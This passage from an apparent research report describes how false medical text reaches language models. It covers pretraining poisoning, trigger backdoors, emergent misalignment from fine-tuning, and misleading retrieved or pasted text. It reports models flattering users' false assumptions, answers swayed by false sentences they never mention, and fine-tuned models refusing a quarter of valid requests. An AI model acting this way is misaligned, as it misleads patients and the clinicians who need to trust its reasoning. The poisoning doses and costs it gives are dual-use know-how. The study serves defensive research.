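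The wording of the question alone could produce such a shift. Under Bayes' rule, the user's phrasing changes the odds in the same way a test result does. Suppose wellness pages make up 2% of the medical text, so the prior odds are 2 to 98. If someone writes "tired but wired", and that phrase is 33 times as common in wellness text as in clinical text, the odds rise to 66 to 98, which gives wellness text a weight of about 40%. A doctor who describes the same patient as having "fatigue for three months, normal thyroid function" would lower that weight.

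The equation is an illustration. A real model contains no list of source types, and nobody has measured such weights for medical questions. The equation is still useful because it separates two things a developer might change. Filtering the corpus changes the text the model learns from, while post-training may mostly change the weights on source types.

### Why fringe terms are most exposed

The Dolma estimates in the previous section imply that about 8,250 documents supported or refuted the claim that vaccines contain microchips, but only about 500 did so for the claim that magnets relieve arthritis. If someone added 250 supporting pages on each subject, the share supporting the microchip claim would rise from 4% to 7%, and the share supporting magnet therapy from 66% to 77%. If the 250 pages refuted magnet therapy instead, the share supporting it would fall to 44%. A model's answers need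 not follow these shares exactly, but a small number of pages can change the balance of text on an obscure subject.

The problem is worse if the user names the fringe diagnosis. Its promoters write most of the text that mentions it, so in the mixture model the name alone gives wellness text nearly all the weight. A user who asks "What are the symptoms of adrenal fatigue?" also assumes that the condition exists, and most pages that answer the question in those words will be written on the same assumption.

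There is little direct evidence on fringe diagnoses. Graf and colleagues make a related argument that an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the text on a subject in languages with little text online, but they did not test it. The harm may be smaller if a model can learn a truthful persona, because it may then apply the skeptical tone of articles about one useless test to another that no one has refuted.

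### Poisoning experiments

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes the best-known medical experiment, which a team at New York University ran. The team used a language model to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. They then replaced some of the ordinary text in The Pile with some of these articles and trained models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch. Clinicians judged passages from the poisoned and clean models for harm without knowing which model had produced them.

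At the lowest dose, the team replaced one million of the 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose. The higher figure probably comes from the smaller model.

A dose of 0.001% is close to what web text already contains. If the estimated 46,000 Dolma documents that blame vaccines for autism were each as long as one of the NYU articles, they would also make up 0.001% of that corpus. About 100,000 Dolma documents oppose the claim and may weaken its effect. But the planted articles had an effect even though the PubMed text in The Pile includes a great deal of accurate writing about vaccines.

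The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, calls this unexpected, but the design of the benchmarks probably explains it. They consist largely of exam questions from across medicine, so few questions cover the poisoned subject. Those that do usually ask the model to pick from a few options, which is easier than writing a safe paragraph of advice. A hospital that chose a model by these scores would therefore be unable to tell whether it had been poisoned.

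The team also estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model from 2023, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The researchers assumed a fixed share of false text, 0.001%, so the number of articles rises in proportion to the corpus. The Llama 2 figure was a calculation, and the researchers could not have retrained GPT-4, although NYU Langone's summary describes the experiment as an attack on both models.

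Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for one kind of attack, the number of poisoned documents need not rise as models and their training data grow. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus, each containing a trigger phrase immediately followed by random gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in all.

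With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared in the prompt and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, less than a sixth of the lowest share used in the NYU study. Graf and colleagues estimated that 0.13% of attempted insertions reach the corpus. At that rate, an attacker using reader comments would need about 190,000 attempts to insert 250 documents.

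Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, so their result does not mean that 250 web pages can make a model diagnose a fictitious disease. The trigger occurs almost nowhere else in the corpus, so the model does not learn a different response to it from clean documents. Other documents do contradict a claim such as "vaccines cause autism", and they become more numerous as the corpus grows. The number of pages needed to establish a false belief may therefore grow too.

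A newly invented disease name is an intermediate case. Like a trigger, it appears in no other text, so a few hundred pages could supply everything the model learns about it. This is an inference, because Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors that made models produce gibberish, switch from English to German or, in fine-tuning, comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and they did not test whether any backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training.

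### From a false fact to a wrong decision

A diagnosis combines many facts, so one false fact may affect a model's conclusions differently from its answers to direct questions about that fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared these effects using capital cities, where the right answer is never in doubt. They further trained eight open models, with between 0.5 billion and 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each false statement appeared 1,000 times in various wordings. They trained matched copies on true statements instead.

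The models then played a guessing game. A board showed eight cities, including the true capital and the false capital from the training data. A program picked the capital using the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was among four named cities. The model did not see the board, and the program could correct one wrong answer. Because the program's rule never changed, any difference in its picks had to come from the model's answers.

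When the researchers compared the two capitals directly, the models trained on false information rated the false capital as more probable in 95.8% to 100% of cases. But in the game, their answers led the program to the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than for the matched copies.

Accuracy in the game usually fell further than this. Google's Gemma-2-9B fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, although it picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. Many of its new errors were for a third city, because a mix of answers that fit the true capital and answers that fit the false one can point to neither. In diagnosis, false material about one disease might similarly lead to the wrong diagnosis of another, and nobody reading the answer would connect the two. The newest model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base from 2026, fell much less, from 99.4% to 96.1%.

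False training could damage a model even when it still answered a direct question correctly. In a version with half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the program's pick changed from the true capital to the false one. The false training had almost erased the model's preference for the true capital without reversing it.

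Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair one of the models by training it on the true statements. Afterwards it preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game, where its decisions used that fact, its accuracy was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. A clean copy given the same extra training reached 88.4% in the game.

That failure occurred after false statements had replaced the true ones. In other runs, the researchers kept the true statements and added the false ones beside them. After correction, accuracy in those runs was 82.7%, so the models kept most of their decision-making ability. Medical text on the web is more like the text in those runs, since quack pages appear beside accurate ones and rarely replace them. The researchers also used far more false text than a normal corpus contains. In runs with two of the smaller models,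 false statements made up 21% to 35% of the training tokens.

Another of their experiments used real misinformation and a much smaller share of false text. In January 2020, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's bushfires. The police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offenses and had charged 24 over alleged deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 false passages, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

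Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so they repeated the story of mass arrests with a different figure. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, passages with the correct count of 24 but the words "arrests for arson" still produced the false story in 58% of answers. A medical model might likewise repeat a quack paper's causal claim, for example that a "toxin" explains the patient's tiredness, without the paper's exact figures. A check that searched answers for those figures would then miss the false claim.

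Tian and Rizoiu also tested one medical subject by training Qwen3.5-9B-Base on false statements about the spleen. On MMLU, a broad exam of 14,042 questions, it scored only 0.2 points lower than a copy trained on truthful statements, so a general exam did not reveal the false material, as in the NYU experiment. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) had earlier examined free-text medical answers in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. They inserted false medical facts by altering a model directly, and the falsehoods spread into its longer answers. This attack requires access to the model itself, so it is a different threat from a bad web page.

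### What post-training removes

Post-training could reduce the effect of false text by teaching the model correct answers directly or, as the results with Alpaca suggest, by making text in the style of a careful expert more probable on every subject. Graf and colleagues measured how much of a planted preference remained after post-training. They trained five models from scratch on web text that contained small amounts of biased comment favoring one brand over a rival. The pairs were Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations (instruction tuning), none of which contained biased text.

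To test each model, they compared the probabilities of two completions that were identical except for the brand names. The table shows how much more often the favored brand won than it did in a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. The "kept" columns show the increase after instruction tuning divided by the increase before it.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.1% of tokens biased | After tuning | Kept | Before tuning, 0.001% of tokens biased | After tuning | Kept |
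|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 4.7 | 3.1 | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 6.5 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |

At the higher dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the false preference after tuning, and the two largest kept under 15%. It is encouraging that the same tuning removed more of the preference from larger models. When the biased text looked like ordinary prose, without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", the largest model kept no measurable false preference.

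In the low-dose columns, however, the effect of 0.001% biased text before tuning grew almost fourfold from the smallest model to the largest. The larger models had also trained on more tokens, so their training data included about 20 times as much biased text, which may explain the growth. After tuning, all five models shifted by 1.5 to 4.2 points, whatever their size. Differences this small could be partly noise, because each of the three brand pairs had only 20 test items.

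Brand preferences are also easy to remove in post-training. Text on the web doesn't settle whether Citroen is better than Renault, so instruction tuning that makes a model more neutral will remove the bias. A false diagnosis is a claim of fact, so removing it requires the right answer, which the model has learned from other text if the disease is well known but may not have learned for a fringe label.

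In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning was more persistent. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on corpora in which 0.1% of the data was harmful, then put the models through post-training. Souly and colleagues note that gibberish backdoors survived both instruction tuning and further training on preferences between answers. But they add that the larger models had trained on less text than usual for their size, so a fully trained model might have behaved differently.

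### What post-training can add

Fine-tuning can also introduce harm. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* deals with attackers who put poisoned examples about prevention, diagnosis or treatment into the fine-tuning data. In June 2025, two research groups reported that the harm can extend beyond medicine.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on examples of an assistant giving bad medical advice, and separately on reckless advice about finance and extreme sports. The models then gave harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects, including what they would do with power over people. In the worst cases, about 40% of answers were harmful. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad examples to general bad behavior "emergent misalignment".

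OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported the same effect in GPT-4o, a 2024 model, after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health and several other subjects. The researchers traced much of it to internal patterns that also became active when the model processed the words of villains and other morally dubious characters. This fits Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis. A malicious speaker is more likely to give dangerous advice thousands of times than a well-meaning one with a few wrong facts, so training on such examples makes the malicious persona more probable in all contexts.

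The OpenAI team also mixed good and bad advice in different proportions. General misbehavior appeared only once bad examples made up between a quarter and three-quarters of the data, depending on the subject. Training on a few hundred good examples then removed most of it. So a handful of wrong answers in a large, mostly sound dataset is unlikely to turn an assistant malicious. The assistant could still learn those particular wrong answers, and tests for general misbehavior would not detect them.

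These results are consistent with those of Graf and colleagues, because the bad text entered at different stages of training. In pretraining, a false claim is one among billions, and the model learns it as something a certain kind of writer would say. Post-training examples define how the assistant itself answers, so a much smaller set of texts can change its behavior on every subject. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own archive of patient questions and answers therefore needs to check that archive more carefully than anyone can check a web crawl. Training on people's ratings adds another risk, because people may prefer answers that agree with them and so train the model toward sycophancy.

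### How far the results carry over to current systems

All these experiments used models that were older than current commercial ones, far smaller, or both. Souly and colleagues' largest corpus was at most about one-fortieth the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The largest model in Tian and Rizoiu's tests had 48 billion parameters but used only 3 billion at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their flagship models.

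The finding most likely to carry over to commercial models is that large models can learn from text that makes up a tiny share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues found this across a twentyfold range of model sizes, and commercial models clearly recall many facts that few pages mention. A developer therefore can't assume that trillions of good tokens will cancel the effect of a few hundred bad pages on an obscure diagnosis.

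It is much less certain that the model will then say what it learned. *TruthfulQA* found that larger models repeated more falsehoods, but mostly in models without post-training. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after instruction tuning, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. We can have little confidence that this trend extends to current models, which would then keep almost nothing of a planted preference. The two largest models in the study don't show a further decline, the tests covered only three pairs of brands, and current models are several orders of magnitude larger. But commercial post-training may remove more of the preference, because it is far more extensive than theirs and uses methods they did not test.

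Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, which may help them detect that a claimed syndrome conflicts with what they have learned about hormones or the immune system. The reasoning could equally carry a false fact through more steps, as happened on some boards in the capitals game. None of the pretraining experiments described here tested a model that reasons this way.

Common medical myths are probably a smaller problem in current systems than fringe diagnoses, because developers know to test for the myths but may never think to ask about a fringe diagnosis. The most direct way to test the effect of pages that promote fringe diagnoses would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a set of those pages and one without, and give both the usual post-training. A developer could do this with moderate-sized models for a small fraction of the cost of a flagship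 model. The test would have to include patients' case histories as well as direct questions about each diagnosis, since Tian and Rizoiu's models could answer a factual question correctly and still get the related decision wrong.

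## False claims that reach the model through search, documents and questions

A model that learned sound medicine in training can still give a false diagnosis because of a false claim it reads while answering a question. The claim may be on a web page found by search, in a discharge note or research paper that someone pasted in, or in the wording of the question. All this text enters the model as one sequence of tokens. Some systems label which parts came from the user and which from a document, but these labels don't indicate whether the text is true.

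Bayes' rule roughly describes how this text combines with what the model learned in training. Suppose training has made the right diagnosis 20 times as probable as a particular wrong one, and the input contains a sentence in favor of the wrong one. If the sentence is worthless as evidence, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 20 to 1. If the model responds as though the sentence favored the wrong diagnosis by 40 to 1, the odds become 20 to 40, making the wrong diagnosis twice as probable as the right one. Models do not do this calculation, but researchers can measure how often a false sentence changes an answer.

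### How far one false sentence moves an answer

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions from five existing datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash model wrote a sentence supporting each wrong option, which produced 48,889 pairs of a wrong option and a misleading sentence. One sentence cites a hospital procedure that treats fever, flank pain and blood in the urine as a kidney infection.

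Each model answered the questions first with no added text and then with one false sentence added. In a third version, each question came with a sentence for every answer option, including a true one for the right answer. The table gives accuracy in each version. "Right answers lost" is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong when one false sentence was added.

| Model and reasoning setting | Question alone | One false sentence | Right answers lost | A sentence for every option |
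|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium | 77.6% | 37.2% | 54.0% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 49.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
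| Mean of all 11 configurations | 71.1% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 70.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the plain questions, but it scored 23 points below GPT-5.4 when one false sentence was added. Most of the models' new errors came from following the false claim rather than from general confusion, since 45.4 of the 51.5 points lost went to the option that the sentence supported. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, did no better than general models.

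Longer reasoning had mixed effects. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to the medium setting lowered its share of lost answers from 39.6% to 36.1%. A similar change in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised the share from 37.5% to 54.0%, even though it improved accuracy on the plain questions.

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 34 of them (38.2%), the model relied on the false claim and gave a wrong answer that could have caused serious harm. At least 75 of the 89 responses were wrong, a much higher share than these models got wrong in the full test, so the 38.2% indicates how dangerous the failures are, not how often they occur.

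The panel also found that the added sentence was clearly false in only 73% of the items, so some "failures" may have been reasonable responses to a defensible claim. Defensible claims do not account for the harm, however, because the share of seriously harmful responses was higher, at 44.6%, among the clearly false items.

On 600 of the questions, Zhou and colleagues warned three models that the added text might be false, outdated or irrelevant, which helped somewhat. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 48.3% of its right answers instead of 62.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28.5% instead of 39.0%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests.

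### Pages that search fetches

A search system picks pages that match the user's words, so a query that names a fringe diagnosis may return mostly pages by its promoters. The model then writes its answer from those pages, and a false claim can appear beside a citation that makes it look checked.

Many people now see such answers without opening a chatbot, because Google places AI summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, analyzed more than 50,000 German health searches from December 2025 and found an AI Overview on over 82% of them. The summaries cited YouTube more than any other site, including hospital, government and medical reference sites, although it accounted for only about 4.4% of citations. Google replied that hospitals and licensed clinicians also publish on YouTube and that results from German searches may not apply elsewhere.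 The citation counts don't measure how many of the summaries were wrong.

In an investigation published in January 2026, *The Guardian* found that one AI Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists told the newspaper that this was the opposite of the right advice, because these patients often struggle to take in enough calories to tolerate treatment. Other summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age or sex, so a person with serious liver disease might mistake an abnormal result for a normal one.

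Google said that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It later removed the summaries for some of the liver searches. A summary based on good sources can still mislead if it gives a range that is correct for one laboratory or one group of patients without saying whom it applies to. The newspaper chose its examples, so they don't provide an error rate.

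In MedMisBench, mean accuracy returned almost to its original level when models saw a true sentence alongside the false ones. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the settings shown in the table, then lost only 4% to 8% of their right answers, but MedGemma still lost 52.0%. This suggests that a strong model can often pick the right claim if a search returns at least one good page. But the test always supplied a true sentence, and a search for an obscure diagnosis may not find one.

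Search can also correct a false claim that came from somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues gave two of the Gemini models a search tool for the 93 hardest questions. After reading a false sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 81.5% of its right answers without search (22 of 27) and 16.1% with it (5 of 31). Flash-Lite improved less, from 78.3% to 40.7%. The counts for Gemini 3.1 Pro are small. The questions are also public, so the search may have found some of the published answers.

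### Claims inside notes and papers

A hospital system may give a model a patient's records, which can contain mistakes. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) describes one way this happens. A doctor records a wrong diagnosis, and colleagues copy it from one progress note to the next. Nobody intends to mislead the model, but each copy makes the diagnosis look better supported, until it reads like confirmed history.

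Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, compared how 20 models respond to false claims in three kinds of text: real discharge notes with an invented recommendation added, health myths from social media, and clinical scenarios written for the test. In one note, the invented recommendation was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus drink cold milk.

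Overall, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims. They accepted nearly half of those in discharge notes but only about 9% of those from social media. An appeal to popular belief lowered acceptance to about 12%, while an appeal to authority raised it to about 35%. OpenAI's models did best, and the most susceptible model accepted more than 60%.

As Zhou and colleagues point out, that study measured whether models accept a false claim, not whether the claim changes a medical decision. MedMisBench measured the decision and found a similar pattern. Models lost 69.5% of their right answers when the false sentence cited an authority such as a guideline or hospital protocol, 65.2% when it was a plain statement without a source, and only 18.5% when it reported what a patient believed. Plain statements misled GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than sentences that cited an authority.

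This pattern is partly sensible. Discharge notes are more reliable than social media posts, and clinicians also check a patient's own diagnosis before accepting it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with labeled sources suggests that a model can learn such differences during training. But the model receives only the text of a note, and anyone can imitate the style of a hospital protocol.

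The effect on models' answers also depends on the kind of false claim. Models lost 64.1% of their right answers when given invented exceptions, such as a contraindication that does not exist, and 60.9% when given false numerical thresholds. They lost 20.9% when given irrelevant details that hinted at the wrong option. A model can ignore a stray detail and still reach the right answer, but a false rule can replace a step in its reasoning.

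Research papers can mislead a model even when their claims are absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, along with the clinical trial reports that answer them. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. The nine models they tested had four possible answers: the outcome with the treatment was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

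Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments, but when given the reports, they mostly answered as if the substitute were a real treatment. When the substitute was a poison, up to 80% of the responses gave no indication that anything was wrong. One model suggested that a "SIM card" in a trial might be a flat, absorbable material.

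The researchers also examined how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, represented the word "toaster" as it read altered trial reports. At first, the model's internal pattern for the word differed from its pattern for a real treatment. After about six mentions, the model consistently represented the toaster as a treatment. Random trial sentences containing the word did not have this effect, so the cause was the consistent story in the reports, not medical language alone.

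Telling the models to be skeptical made them answer "uncertain" more often. Even then, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments. The researchers also tried two other remedies on two small models. Having a second model flag implausible evidence helped only slightly, as did having the model first answer from its own knowledge. The most recent commercial models in the study were GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may do better.

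Many of the prompts asked only what the studies showed, so a model that accurately summarizes an absurd trial isn't necessarily recommending the treatment. Failing to include a warning is more serious, because a patient who reads that heroin improved an outcome needs to know that something is wrong with the source.

### Assumptions in the user's question

The low figure for patients' claims in MedMisBench may understate the risk when patients type their own questions. The benchmark's sentences described the patient in the third person, as in "the patient claims", so the model could treat the belief as one more fact about the case. When the user holds the false belief, sycophancy also becomes a risk, because models tend to agree with what the user seems to believe or want.

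In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested sycophancy with requests that no accurate answer could satisfy. Each request treated a drug's brand name and generic name as two different medicines, for example by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. All the models had matched such names almost perfectly in an earlier test, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, turning down 21 of the 50.

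These models had the right fact but did not use it. Changing the prompt could largely fix this in the stronger models. When Chen and colleagues added that the model could refuse and should first recall the relevant facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 47 of 50 cases. But a patient who doesn't know that the two names refer to the same drug would not know to add such a reminder.

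The researchers also fine-tuned two models on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests. GPT-4o-mini's refusals of illogical requests about cancer drugs, which were not in the training examples, rose from 12 to 100 out of 100. But after fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests, and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues considered this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would still be a serious drawback in a medical service, though 20 requests are too few to measure the rate precisely. OpenAI and Meta have since released newer models.

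A user can also influence an answer without stating anything false. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *This Treatment Works, Right?* They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same clinical trial summaries with opposite questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged whether each pair of answers reached the same conclusion about the evidence.

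The conclusions agreed in 72.0% of the opposite pairs, compared with 76.2% when a model answered the same positive question twice. The wording therefore had a real but modest effect of about four percentage points. The 24% disagreement between repeated answers to the same question is a larger problem, though some of it may come from the judging model rather than the answers.

The gap grew in conversations where the user kept pressing a view. The user first asked about the treatment, then cited a friend's experience, then asked for agreement, and finally thanked the model for its recommendation, whether or not it had made one. Agreement across these conversations was 70.7%, compared with 78.4% when the positive conversation ran twice. The gap generally widened from turn to turn, except with GPT-5.1. Yun and colleagues found no significant difference between technical and plain language, and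 they did not test a remedy.

When a patient's question rests on a false assumption, doctors often decline to answer it as asked. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,103 questions that clinicians handled this way on AskDocs, a Reddit forum. These came from about 33,000 exchanges, so the test covers a minority of patient questions.

In an example modeled on the real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how best to take out a splinter. She has stubbed her toe, and it is now red. An infected foot can quickly become dangerous for someone with diabetes, so she needs a doctor to examine it. GPT-5 told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was getting worse, but then gave her steps for dealing with it.

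The researchers tested models on 100 of the questions. They measured how often a response corrected at least one false assumption and how often it gave information that treated the assumption as acceptable. A response could do both. The table shows the results for the two strongest models, with and without attempted remedies.

| Prompt | GPT-5 corrected | Opus 4.5 corrected | GPT-5 still went along | Opus 4.5 still went along |
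|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 88% | 78% | 73% | 60% |
| Instruction to identify false assumptions first | 85% | 84% | 72% | 55% |
| List of the assumptions the doctor had corrected | 100% | 99% | 60% | 33% |
| Retrieved medical text | 75% | 69% | 67% | 49% |

Even when Claude Opus 4.5 had the doctor's list of false assumptions, it went along with them in a third of its answers. The main difficulty was therefore withholding the answer the user had asked for, rather than spotting the assumption. Sambara and colleagues suggest that training may contribute, because developers reward answers that users like, and users usually want their question answered. Retrieval reduced both measures, perhaps because the retrieved passages covered the subject of the question but not the assumption.

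The test is strict, since any description of how to remove the splinter counts as going along with the assumption, even if the model also tells the woman to see a doctor. But a brief warning in a long answer may have little effect. The researchers reviewed ten responses in which GPT-5 had corrected an assumption, and in three of them the correction made up at most 5% of the text.

### Influence that the answer does not mention

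A clinician who reads only the final answer may not be able to tell that a false sentence changed it. Linzmayer and Elhadad used 8,627 of the MedMisBench questions to compare the benchmark's invented medical evidence with sentences that said the wrong option was correct but gave no reason.

Bare assertions changed more answers than invented evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after reading invented evidence and 49% after reading an assertion. The figures were 43% and 62% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 63% and 73% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Invented evidence may change fewer answers because it contains a medical claim that the model can compare with what it has learned, which a bare assertion lacks.

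GPT-5.4's final response did not mention the assertion in 87% of cases or the invented evidence in 52%. Of the responses that did not mention the assertion, 61% had still adopted it, compared with only 2% for the evidence. If an answer does not mention a doubtful sentence in the notes, the model may have ignored the sentence or followed it. The two open models mentioned the false sentence far more often in their written reasoning than in their answers, but OpenAI does not show users GPT-5.4's full reasoning.

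To find out when the false sentence took effect, the researchers examined 40 reasoning traces in which the DeepSeek model reached the wrong answer without mentioning the sentence. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the same question with the false sentence removed, and had the model finish the reasoning 30 times. Any remaining tendency toward the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning already written.

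With invented evidence, the model typically gave the wrong answer half the time once it had about 35% of the original reasoning, compared with about 72% for an assertion. This suggests that invented evidence distorts the reasoning early, while an assertion acts closer to the conclusion. The experiment did not include normal reasoning, in which a model might also settle on its answer late.

They also had another model look for signs of outside influence. When set to wrongly flag 5% of normal cases, it caught 78% of the corrupted decisions from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but at most 32% from any model's final response. The researchers wrote its instructions after studying the same data, so it would probably do worse on new cases.

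### New evidence and false evidence

A developer can't solve these problems by making a model ignore any text that contradicts its training, because medicine changes. A model trained before 2017 needed to use the new American blood pressure threshold when it read the guideline, even though most of its training text gave the old one. A false threshold in an invented protocol contradicts the training text in the same way.

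When Linzmayer and Elhadad added a true sentence instead of a false one, all three models chose the right answer more than 88% of the time. A model that gave less weight to added text might lose some of that benefit. Mo and colleagues used made-up words such as "blirbex" as treatments. A model should perhaps accept these if the trial reports are sound, because a drug approved after its training would look just as unfamiliar. It should not accept mustard gas as a treatment on the same evidence. Mo and colleagues argue that it is unclear what limit developers should set, but that current models have none.

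Bayes' rule would separate these cases by their likelihood ratios. A document from a medical society's own website has a high ratio because the society rarely publishes a false threshold there, while the words "the new guideline says" in a pasted note have a ratio close to 1 because anyone can type them.

Suppose the probability that a threshold has changed is 1% before the model reads anything. A document with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises it to about 91%, while a sentence with a ratio of 2 raises it only to about 2%. The starting probability that mustard gas works as a treatment is so low that even the first document should leave the claim improbable. Learned knowledge can protect a model against absurd claims like this, but a plausible new threshold is much harder to judge without knowing where it came from. A system that passes on a document's text without its publisher, date or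 retraction status removes the information the model would need to judge it.

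## How quack diagnoses spread through AI systems

Quack diagnoses can be false in different ways. The disease may not exist, the patient may be ill but no evidence supports the proposed explanation, or a laboratory may have measured something real that has nothing to do with the complaint. A model needs different knowledge to recognize each kind, and the harm to patients also differs.

### Types of quack diagnosis

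The simplest case is an invented disease. On April Fools' Day 2006, the *BMJ* described "motivational deficiency disorder", a form of extreme laziness that could kill by reducing the motivation to breathe. The joke mocked companies that turn ordinary life into illness. An expert can reject an invented disease because no clinic has ever seen a patient with it. This may be harder for a model, because some real diseases are so rare that hardly anyone has written about them. Someone who accepts an invented diagnosis may leave the real cause of their symptoms untreated.

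"Adrenal fatigue" is an unsupported explanation for real exhaustion. Its promoters claim that the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, wear out and make too little of the hormone cortisol. *Adrenal fatigue does not exist*, a 2016 systematic review by Flavio Cadegiani and Claudio Kater, examined 58 studies that had measured cortisol in healthy or exhausted people. The results contradicted one another, many of the studies had used unsuitable methods, and the review found no support for the condition. The Endocrine Society, a professional body of hormone specialists, also holds that no scientific proof supports it.

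The label "adrenal fatigue" can hide a treatable disease. In Addison's disease, the adrenal glands really do fail, and the patient can die without hormone replacement. Doctors can detect it with blood tests, but a person who has already accepted the label may never have them. More often, the tiredness comes from a common condition such as anemia, an underactive thyroid, sleep apnea or depression.

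The remedies also carry risks. In 2018 Akturk and colleagues analyzed 12 supplements sold for adrenal support and found thyroid hormone in all of them and steroid hormones in most. Steroids can suppress the adrenal glands' own hormone production, so a person who takes enough of them and then stops suddenly can develop the hormone deficiency that the supplements were supposed to treat.

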